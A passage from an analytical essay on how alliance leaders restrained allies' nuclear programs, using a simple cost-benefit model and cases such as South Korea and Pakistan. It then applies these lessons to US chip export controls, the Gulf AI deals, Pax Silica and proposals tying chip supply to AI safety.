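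Pakistan finished its bomb even while it was receiving billions of dollars in American aid. Cleary studied American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan and concluded that governments are most likely to give up making nuclear fuel if they consider their relationship with the United States vital and believe that fuel-making would threaten it. Pakistan's government valued the aid in the 1980s but had little reason to fear losing it.

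### The ally's choice

Suppose an ally has a weapons program and the leader of its bloc wants it to stop. Let V be the value of the program to the ally, p the chance that the leader will catch and punish it, L what the punishment would cost it, and G what the leader offers for stopping. If the ally continues, it can expect V minus p × L. If it stops, it gets G. It therefore stops when

p × L + G > V

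No government does this calculation with real numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities for any of the eight cases. But the inequality helps separate influences that are easy to confuse.

The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that the leader finds the program multiplied by the chance that the leader then punishes the ally. If the first is 90 percent and the second is 20 percent, p is 0.18. In the 1980s American officials knew enough about Pakistan's program to act but were unwilling to.

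The ally's loss from punishment, L, depends on what it gets from the leader and cannot get elsewhere. Lanoszka cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who found that states seldom sanction their allies, but that when they do, they are more likely to win concessions than when they sanction adversaries.

The value of the leader's offer, G, includes only what the ally would not get anyway. Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that inducements work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe replies in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book, that the two are mirror images and that inducements should also work if they are credible and generous enough. He thinks inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their weapons programs. His explanation fits the aid Pakistan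 received in the 1980s better than the conditional offer of attack aircraft it turned down in 1976.

The value of the program, V, rises with the danger an ally faces and falls as it gains confidence in its protector. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, find that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees consider the bomb essential to their security. Miller objects that this does not explain West Germany's interest in the bomb. West Germany had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally, including a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and even physical access to American nuclear weapons.

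V also depends on whether the ally can complete its program. If suppliers refuse to sell it a reprocessing plant, the rest of the program is less valuable. France's delay probably lowered V for Park Chung-hee while the threatened loss of an American loan kept L high.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. L is 100 throughout, and at the start p is 0.5, G is 10 and V is 55.

| Change | p × L + G | V | Ally's decision |
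|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 | Stops |
| The leader needs the ally for a war, so p falls to 0.4 | 50 | 55 | Continues |
| The leader withdraws troops, so V rises to 65 | 60 | 65 | Continues |
| The ally expects the leader's offer whatever it does, so G falls to 0 | 50 | 55 | Continues |

### The leader's choice

A leader's threat to punish an ally is credible only if carrying it out would harm the leader less than tolerating the program. If it would do more harm, an ally that understands this will see almost no chance of being punished, however good the leader's spies are. The war in Afghanistan put President Reagan in this position with Pakistan.

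The Ford administration had a similar problem with Iran, according to Cleary. After India's nuclear test in 1974, an interviewer quoted the shah as saying that Iran would have a nuclear weapon "without any doubt." But his government was central to American policy in the region. It was planning a large reactor program, with American sales estimated at $6.8 billion, and it could also buy from France or West Germany. American negotiators proposed that Iran reprocess fuel only in a plant shared with other countries, an idea that Henry Kissinger supported in public and called a "fraud" in private. The two governments had not signed an agreement when the shah fell.

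The United States became less willing to tolerate new nuclear programs over time, and scholars disagree about why. Miller's book argues that China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974 convinced American officials that each new nuclear power would lead to others. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, is less sure that 1964 was such a sharp break. He quotes the CIA's prediction, in a May 1957 memorandum, that if France began making weapons on its own, West Germany would almost certainly follow. Coe puts more weight on the Soviet Union, arguing that if the United States let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would let its own allies have it too, and both would lose influence over them. On either account, the United States saw more harm in a new nuclear ally in 1975 than in 1957. This may be one reason it pressed South Korea so much harder than France.

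Congress can also make a threat more credible by passing laws that require sanctions, because a president then has to defy or change the law to avoid imposing them. Miller therefore considers the American threat credible from the late 1970s on. Waivers weaken this effect, as they did with Pakistan.

The largest punishments tend to be the least credible. Ending the alliance would hurt an ally most, but it would also do the leader considerable harm. If the leader instead refuses to finance a reactor, the ally suffers less, but the leader loses little more than a sale. A leader may therefore do better to threaten a modest punishment it would actually impose. In the illustration, a 50 percent chance of losing 100 was enough to stop the ally, but a 10 percent chance of losing 300 would not be, because p × L + G would be only 40.

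### Counting allies

By Lanoszka's counts, over half of the roughly thirty states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States, while only three had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. This seems to suggest that the Soviet Union controlled its allies better, or that American protection did little to discourage proliferation.

But the two figures count different kinds of allies. In Lanoszka's table, the states aligned with the United States include some without a defense treaty, such as Israel and South Africa. The Soviet figure covers only treaty allies, so it leaves out Iraq and Libya, which the table lists as aligned with Moscow without a treaty. Comparing the two European alliances is fairer. Five of fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb by the 1970s, or 36 percent, against one of seven Warsaw Pact members, or 14 percent. One more Warsaw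 Pact case would have doubled the Soviet figure. The Soviet Union also restrained its European allies by controlling their fuel and, at times, by invading them, so the difference is weak evidence about security guarantees.

Several studies have tested statistically whether security guarantees work. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined an analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons.

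Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished three kinds of commitment, including alliances and nuclear weapons a protector stations abroad. He argued that a commitment can calm an ally's fear of abandonment while increasing its fear of entrapment. A threatened state may therefore turn down some kinds of help, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil. According to Lanoszka, Reiter found that troop deployments can strengthen an alliance and curb proliferation, which agrees with Lanoszka's own view that allies care most about troops.

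Other results are less encouraging. Lanoszka describes one analysis in which states allied with a major power were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons or even consider them. In another, nuclear protectors discouraged allies from advancing their nuclear programs, but states with and without protectors were about equally likely to have a program. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested explanations from statistical studies and found that few were strong and even fewer improved predictions. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, welcomed this finding and noted that other experts had reached similar conclusions.

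Part of the trouble is that scholars disagree about which states had a program. Lanoszka complains that the usual data sets include Indonesia because of what its leaders said but leave out Japan, Italy and West Germany, which sought enrichment and reprocessing while deflecting international scrutiny. Even the best-known cases are disputed. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014), a draft paper on how alliance treaties make guarantees believable, cites South Korea and Taiwan as countries that did not pursue nuclear weapons, largely because of their American alliances. Lanoszka's table, which uses dates compiled by other scholars, shows weapons activity in South Korea from 1959 to 1978 and in Taiwan from 1967 to 1977 and again in 1987 and 1988. There are only about thirty cases in the world, so reclassifying these two could change a study's result.

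### Allies that never start

Sanctions look like a poor tool if one counts only the programs they stopped. Fuhrmann, in Saunders and colleagues, cites Miller's book as finding that sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases in which a program had already begun (about 14 percent). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Counting Pakistan as a failure is somewhat harsh, because outside pressure probably delayed its program.

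Such a count leaves out governments that never start a program because they can see in advance that p × L + G is greater than V. Most governments that do start have already allowed for sanctions and still find that V is greater, so imposing the sanctions they expected gives them no new reason to stop.

Miller argues that governments with a weapons program under way may still stop if they misjudged the punishment they would face. Some underestimate how likely it is, as South Korea and Taiwan did when they began their programs before Congress passed the sanctions laws of the 1970s. Others underestimate how much damage it would do. Iraq and Iran made this mistake, and both backed down, Iran only for a time, after many countries imposed sanctions together. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can halt an existing program if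 the country depends on the United States and did not expect sanctions.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* tests the deterrence argument using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that dependence on the United States began to discourage new programs once the threat of sanctions became credible, as his argument predicts. Nearly a dozen countries started programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

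Much else changed in the 1970s, however. Julia Macdonald, also writing in Saunders and colleagues, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting sales at about the same time, which makes the effect of American policy hard to isolate. Fuhrmann suggests that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may also reflect the effects of the NPT. Miller controls for whether each country had ratified the treaty, and the pattern holds. But a treaty can also affect countries whether or not they have ratified it, for example by making it easier to organize sanctions against any of them.

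Domestic politics might produce the same pattern. Lanoszka summarizes Etel Solingen's argument that leaders who stake their rule on trade and economic growth avoid nuclear weapons because the bomb would frighten off business partners, while inward-looking leaders can use it to stir up nationalism. Many countries that depend on American trade have outward-looking leaders, who might have avoided the bomb even if the United States had never threatened them. Miller finds that only insulated, inward-looking governments have sought nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, which both arguments would predict. American threats probably deterred some programs, but the evidence does not show how many.

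### Who gets a guarantee

A state with a dangerous enemy is more likely both to want the bomb and to get a protector. Protected states could therefore show unusual interest in the bomb even if every guarantee reduced that interest. Gerzhoy counts twelve failures among 27 states under American protection, but there might have been even more without it.

How serious the problem is depends on why leaders make commitments. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014) examines where states stationed nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000. It finds that they did so mainly to protect allies and project military power, and that preventing proliferation played little part. But the allies most in need of protection were often the most tempted to build a bomb, so a study that does not measure the danger each ally faced will still make guarantees look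 less effective than they are.

A simple comparison can also overstate the effect of guarantees. A leader may renew its guarantee because an ally has already agreed to give up nuclear weapons, as the United States did when West Germany signed the NPT. The comparison would then wrongly treat the guarantee as the cause of the ally's decision. A weapons program can also win an ally a better guarantee, and Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation and great-power commitments influence each other.

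South Korea's interest in the bomb grew after the US troop withdrawal of 1970. This sequence supports the view that security guarantees matter, though the evidence is circumstantial and comes from one country.

### Whether assurance and coercion work only together

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if the person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, distinguishes this assurance, which is part of any threat, from a promise to defend an ally. Scholars who say that coercion needs assurance often mean both, but the nuclear cases support the need for one more strongly than the other.

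Schelling's kind is necessary as a matter of logic. Let q be the chance that the ally will suffer the punishment even if it stops. Stopping is then worth only G minus q × L, and the ally stops when

(p − q) × L + G > V

In the illustration, a q of just 0.1 lowers the left side from 60 to 50, and the ally continues. If q is as large as p, the threat adds nothing. The warning President Carter wanted to give Park in 1977 came close to this, because Carter planned to withdraw the troops anyway. Knopf knew of no study that had measured how often threats fail for this reason.

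A promise to defend the ally is less clearly necessary. Taiwan closed its program years after its defense treaty ended, though its relapses suggest that V stayed high without a guarantee. South Korea received both threats and reassurance, and gave up its plant within months. Russia threatened North Korea in the early 1990s without offering either kind of assurance, and North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

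Assurance without threats has a poor record, but it has not had a fair test. Pakistan built the bomb while receiving aid it had little fear of losing, but it never got what it wanted most, a promise of defense against India. West Germany had a strong guarantee and was still interested in nuclear weapons, which is evidence against relying on guarantees alone.

The inequality also clarifies the dispute between Gerzhoy and Lanoszka over threats to abandon an ally. Such a threat raises L because the ally has more to lose, but it may also raise V by making the ally doubt that anyone will protect it. If L in the illustration rises from 100 to 140, the left side rises from 60 to 80, and the ally will continue only if its new fears raise V to 80 or more. The cases do not show which effect is usually larger, partly because the United States rarely made such threats openly.

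An alliance leader will find it hard to make its assurances believable when it has other disputes with the ally. If it keeps sanctions in place for other reasons after the ally stops its weapons program, the ally gains little by stopping. Miller (2019) therefore recommends prompt and meaningful relief, and sometimes lifting sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. Elections also make assurances harder to believe because a president cannot bind the next one, as Park learned when Carter succeeded Ford.

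## Chip supply as leverage over partners' AI programs

Dependence on a bloc leader came closest to explaining which nuclear programs stopped, and a country that wants to train frontier AI depends on foreign suppliers for nearly everything. It needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Since 2023 the United States has used its position in the chip trade to extract promises from its partners, much as it used reactor finance with South Korea. It has mainly asked them to keep American technology away from China, and has rarely asked how safely they train their own models.

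### What a partner has to buy

An AI chip passes through several countries before anyone trains a model on it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) and a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) name the most important companies in this supply chain.

| Supply | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as its only major competitors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
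| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud access, meaning rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |

O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of this supply chain. Haydn Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Supplier cooperation should therefore be easier to organize than it was against Pakistan, whose agents could buy centrifuge parts from ordinary industrial firms.

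But the same concentration gives several allies leverage over Washington. American companies design the chips but rely on TSMC to make most of them, and TSMC cannot make them without Dutch machines. The United States also needs allies' help to control sales to China. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of other chipmaking equipment. Either country could weaken the controls by lifting its restrictions.

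The foreign direct product rule gives the United States some leverage because it extends American export controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The United States can threaten to use the rule against a factory in Taiwan, but carrying out the threat would hurt its own chip supply.

American leverage is therefore greatest over countries that buy chips without helping to make them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) can offer money and electricity but has no chip factory that anyone else needs, so its position is closer to South Korea's in 1975 than the Netherlands' position is.

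A buyer also cannot escape this leverage by stockpiling chips. Belfield points out that new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, and MIRI adds that chips wear out. A country that loses its supplier keeps its existing chips but falls behind. Taiwan similarly had to keep buying reactor fuel.

### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

In October 2023 the United States began requiring licenses for sales of advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and much of the rest of the Middle East. American officials worried most about sales to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and had invested in Chinese technology firms. The officials feared that American technology would reach China through G42 and wanted it to cut these ties.

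G42 largely gave in. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, and a few months later its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, which they said covered the secure and responsible development of AI. This came closer than any other American deal to setting a condition on how a partner trains its models. But the companies' announcement included no test that a model had to pass, and the American pressure behind the deal had been about China.

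The demand had some of the features that helped in the nuclear cases. It was narrow, G42 could comply without humiliation, and outsiders could check whether Huawei equipment was still in the building. A demand for safe training would be harder to check, since a visitor to a data center cannot see whether anyone has tested the model inside it.

### The tiers of January 2025

Just before it left office, President Joe Biden's administration tried to set terms for chip sales worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. Every other country, including friendly ones such as Israel, Poland, India and the UAE, faced a limit through 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the company's leading model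 of 2022. Companies that met American security standards could get more.

The standards included guarding buildings, protecting networks, screening staff and reporting where the chips were. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. These requirements were meant to prevent theft and diversion, so a company could have met them and still trained a dangerous model carelessly.

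Still, the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system with written standards, to which a later administration could have added a safety standard. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that in May 2025, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The partners avoided the rule without conceding anything. The change of president surely mattered, but G42, bargaining alone, had not been able to get its terms withdrawn.

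### The Gulf deals

That same month Trump visited the Gulf and made deals with individual countries. He and the Emirati government announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The press reported that up to 500,000 chips a year were under discussion, a fifth of them for G42. In return the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion. Saudi Arabia made its own arrangements through Humain, a new state-backed AI company.

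Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Since a GB300 is at least twice as powerful as an H100, each company could get more computing power than the tier rule would have allowed its entire country without special approval.

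None of the published terms dealt with how G42 or Humain would train models. The administration had added a demand for investment to its older demand about China. This made the leverage less one-sided, because a government promised billions of dollars in data centers has more to lose by cutting off the chips.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department brought its partners together in a group called Pax Silica. The founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, commits its signatories to coordinate in protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to reduce "coercive dependencies." They also say they will "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to every layer of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment called this a reversal from the tier rule and noted in March 2026 that the group had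 not attached any licensing requirements.

Pax Silica grew quickly. The Netherlands joined in June 2026. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, calls it an important addition because of ASML, though the two governments still disagreed about restrictions in the American MATCH Act. The European Union signed the same week, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner to use what that partner does best. He thinks the group is the best available vehicle for American technology policy, but he acknowledges complaints that it is nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and he found few tangible results.

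One of those results is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 economies signed at the group's June summit. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment." They want AI systems to be "secure and trusted" but set no standard for training one. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The United States was using its position to discourage the kind of rules a safety condition would require.

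On November 15, 2026, the United States signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine of its partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they agreed on common definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and planned five working groups, but took on no treaty obligations. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as combating unauthorized transfer or misuse. Misuse could include using a model to do harm, but Radar Digital's account is about illicit transfers and unauthorized access.

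*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the declaration's signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

### The rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country's data center. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Throughout, the rule uses "super intelligence," the term that an executive order had substituted for "artificial intelligence." The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*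 (2026) disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units on the scale that American regulators use for chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, a small number for frontier AI. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

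The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion." Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration the day the rule came out. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licenses if the sellers file reports. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, which is likely to leave Malaysia more dependent on American computing.

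Governments as well as companies could face penalties. The department wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. This threatens partner governments more explicitly than anything in the Pax Silica texts. In return, the rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide license requirement, which the department said it had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the rescission also removed the separate export classification for model weights.

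The department did give some safety reasons, fearing that Chinese companies would use the computing power to train models that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the license requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an Emirati or Brazilian company would not break the rule by training an equally dangerous model without safeguards. Officials could probably add conditions about training without rewriting the regulations, though they have shown little sign of wanting to. They judge applications for data centers with Chinese customers case by case and have attached security conditions to chip licenses before.

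### China's draft controls and downloadable models

China's main offering to other countries has been models whose weights anyone can download. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*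 (2026).

The draft gives China little leverage over anyone who already has the weights. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running and copying it whatever China later decides, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer may have attached a license, but would have to enforce it in court. China is in a position somewhat like the Soviet Union's in 1959, when the Soviets withheld a prototype bomb from China after giving it much of what it needed to build one.

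China does keep some influence over future releases. Users who want the newest version depend on China continuing to release it, and the draft would let officials stop or delay a release. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had predicted such pressure in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, where they expected national security agencies in the leading countries to oppose the free release of models once these became useful as weapons. China has more control over closed models that its companies run for foreign customers, because the companies can cut off access to their servers.

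Freely available Chinese models also weaken American leverage. A partner that Washington refuses to supply with models can download a Chinese one. The Carnegie Endowment warned in March 2026 that the time for American technology to offer "credible alternatives" was running out in countries such as India. But the partner still needs chips to run the Chinese model, and the best ones are American. Chinese developers need these chips too. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas. The American rule on rented chips could therefore also reduce the supply of Chinese models to everyone else.

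### Proposals to tie chips to safety

American officials have shown that they can make chip sales conditional, and several proposals would make safety the condition. O'Keefe and Belfield each wrote one in 2024, when the American government was more interested in regulating frontier AI than it is now. Under MIRI's more drastic plan, member countries would stop working toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to build it safely.

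| Proposal | Rule | How others would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI to common standards, share its benefits and keep dangerous models from nonmembers | Inspections by an international body, members' reviews of one another, national intelligence | Expulsion, with the loss of frontier AI hardware and software |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Members sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards | A registry of chips, random audits, later monitoring features in the chips themselves | No new chips until the country complies |
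| MIRI's coalition | Members halt dangerous AI development and move their AI chips into monitored clusters | Auditors, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, inspections within 24 hours | Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizure or disabling of hardware |

The parts of O'Keefe's plan are meant to support each other. Regulation places a burden on countries, so richer members would compensate the others, perhaps with cash or cheap access to models. Export controls on nonmembers would keep them from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. Experts would first test a model for specific dangerous capabilities, and if it had none, only each country's own laws would apply to it.

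O'Keefe acknowledges that generous benefits could backfire if a country took its chips and model weights and then left. He also expects governments to be lenient toward their own leading companies, and even more lenient toward military AI they build themselves. He writes that the plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. That assumption seems doubtful for a company like G42, whose chairman was a senior official of the government that would regulate it.

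Belfield models his rule on Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without IAEA safeguards. He would set up an equivalent agency for AI and let it decide who qualifies for chips. He wants the controls to be narrow and estimates that they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Countries that had regulated their own developers would have a reason to join, because they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut them as a tax haven does.

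His checks are more specific than O'Keefe's. Each chip would have a unique number, and auditors would follow it from owner to owner. In one method he describes, auditors send a coded challenge to random chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns this without seeing what the chip was computing. Inspectors could then visit a data center to make sure nobody had tampered with the monitoring. These checks show where large training runs are happening, so that regulators can demand tests of the resulting models, but they don't show directly that a model is safe.

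Belfield concedes that his agreement would encourage smuggling and attempts to build rival chips. In 2024 he could cite assessments that diversion was fairly small. By November 2026 the Commerce Department considered the risk of diversion unacceptable in five countries, which suggests that a registry would have to deal with more of it than he expected. He also expects buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent the controls. His scheme assumes that frontier training will continue to need very large numbers of chips in one place. If better algorithms made small clusters sufficient, or developers learned to spread training over many sites, withholding chips would give the supplier much less leverage.

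O'Keefe and Belfield both leave the United States in control of most of the chip supply, so their penalty of cutting off chips mostly could not be used against the United States. It will not cut itself off from Nvidia. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply it, but both depend on American protection.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes an alliance that the United States and China would both have to join. It compares this to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It distinguishes the plan from nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology from the wrong people, because the plan would stop superpowers and large corporations too. With their close allies, the United States and China would control nearly every source of advanced chips, and other countries could hardly train a frontier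 model without those chips. Members could not fund, host or teach banned research anywhere, and a country that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralize its own chip clusters.

The most severe penalties here are close to acts of war, so other countries might doubt that the coalition would impose them. MIRI in effect answers that tolerating a banned program would be worse, since it believes that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone. The threat would be credible if American and Chinese leaders shared that belief, and they would probably not have joined the coalition otherwise. O'Keefe's and Belfield's penalties require much less agreement about the danger, because a supplier that refuses to sell chips loses little more than the sale.

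MIRI also admits that coalition members would have to monitor countries outside the coalition, which would be hardest for small states with little intelligence capacity, and that researchers might move abroad. To address some of these problems, MIRI proposes that the richest members pay for much of the monitoring and that newcomers get access to supervised computing.

### A joint project outside the two leaders

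Partners could try to depend less on their suppliers instead of accepting conditions on supplies. Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are mid-sized economies with real AI talent and resources, and many are American allies.

They argue that such countries now have to choose between two kinds of vulnerability. If they adopt American or Chinese models, the supplier could copy their data, hold back its best systems or cut them off. If they refuse both, they may fall behind economically and militarily. None could afford to escape this choice alone. By the authors' figures, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000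 combined. The authors expect that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster it runs on will cost about $20.6 billion.

A group could share these costs, because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialized chips. The authors count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to recruit many of them. They concede that the partnership could not match American or Chinese spending, but they point to the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money.

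The project would free its members from foreign models much sooner than from foreign chips. Under the proposal, it should concentrate on models instead of trying to end every dependency at once. Its gigafactories would presumably run largely on American-designed chips, whose supply Washington could still limit. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members, though, the group could bargain with ASML's machines and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Either side would then hurt itself by carrying out a threat.

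The blueprint aims for reliable and trustworthy AI, and a careful joint project might be safer than several hurried national ones. But if the project became reckless, outsiders would have less leverage over it through chip supply than over a country that rents its chips from Microsoft.

### Who would write the rules

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation of AI, share chips with trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but thinks a closed group of chip suppliers making rules for other countries would struggle with verification and legitimacy. It could not see what was happening in the countries it excluded, and countries are less willing to obey rules they did not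 help to shape. An engineered disease or an AI system out of human control would harm nonmembers too, and many poorer countries have weak health systems and computer defenses.

Ryan would start a United Nations process on verification and eventually give a broader body the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. He acknowledges that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for biological weapons after years of negotiation. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also evidence that negotiations open to all countries can last a decade without producing an agreement.

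His objection applies less to O'Keefe, who would admit most countries willing to accept the rules and wants poorer countries to help design the benefits from the start. It applies more to Belfield, who thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it. Belfield answers that export controls already bar China from advanced chips, so an agreement with published conditions would at least give China a way to regain access.

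Ryan points to the NPT and the IAEA as institutions designed for rivals as well as friends. That is true of the NPT, and its broad membership helped the United States argue that South Korea should keep its promises. But the treaty allowed South Korea to have a reprocessing plant. The United States stopped the sale of the plant by pressing South Korea, while Canada held up its own reactor deal and France, the seller, delayed its approval. The United States was applying a stricter rule that South Korea had no part in writing. The rule's lack of legitimacy did not prevent the United States from enforcing it, but it left South Koreans with a lasting grievance about unequal treatment.

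## Whether two blocs would restrain reckless AI developers better than many independent powers

The pressure that worked on South Korea might also work on a country that buys American AI chips. The claim that two AI blocs would be safer than many independent AI powers requires more than that. It has several steps:

1. A reckless developer in any country could do harm far beyond that country's borders.
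2. In a two-bloc world, most AI powers would depend on the United States or China for protection, chips or models.
3. A bloc leader would learn of an ally's reckless project before it did serious harm.
4. The leader would want to stop it.
5. The ally would give in, because nobody else would supply what the leader withheld, and the leader could check that the project had ended.
6. In a multipolar world, nobody would have this hold over a reckless power.
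7. A two-bloc world would therefore have fewer reckless projects.

Most of these steps can be tested against the nuclear cases. Restraint tended to succeed when the ally was dependent on the leader, the leader found out early, other suppliers cooperated, someone could check the result, and the leader wanted restraint enough to make sacrifices for it. But even if every earlier step is true, the conclusion doesn't fully follow, because the argument includes nothing that would restrain the leaders themselves.

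### How an AI project differs from a nuclear program

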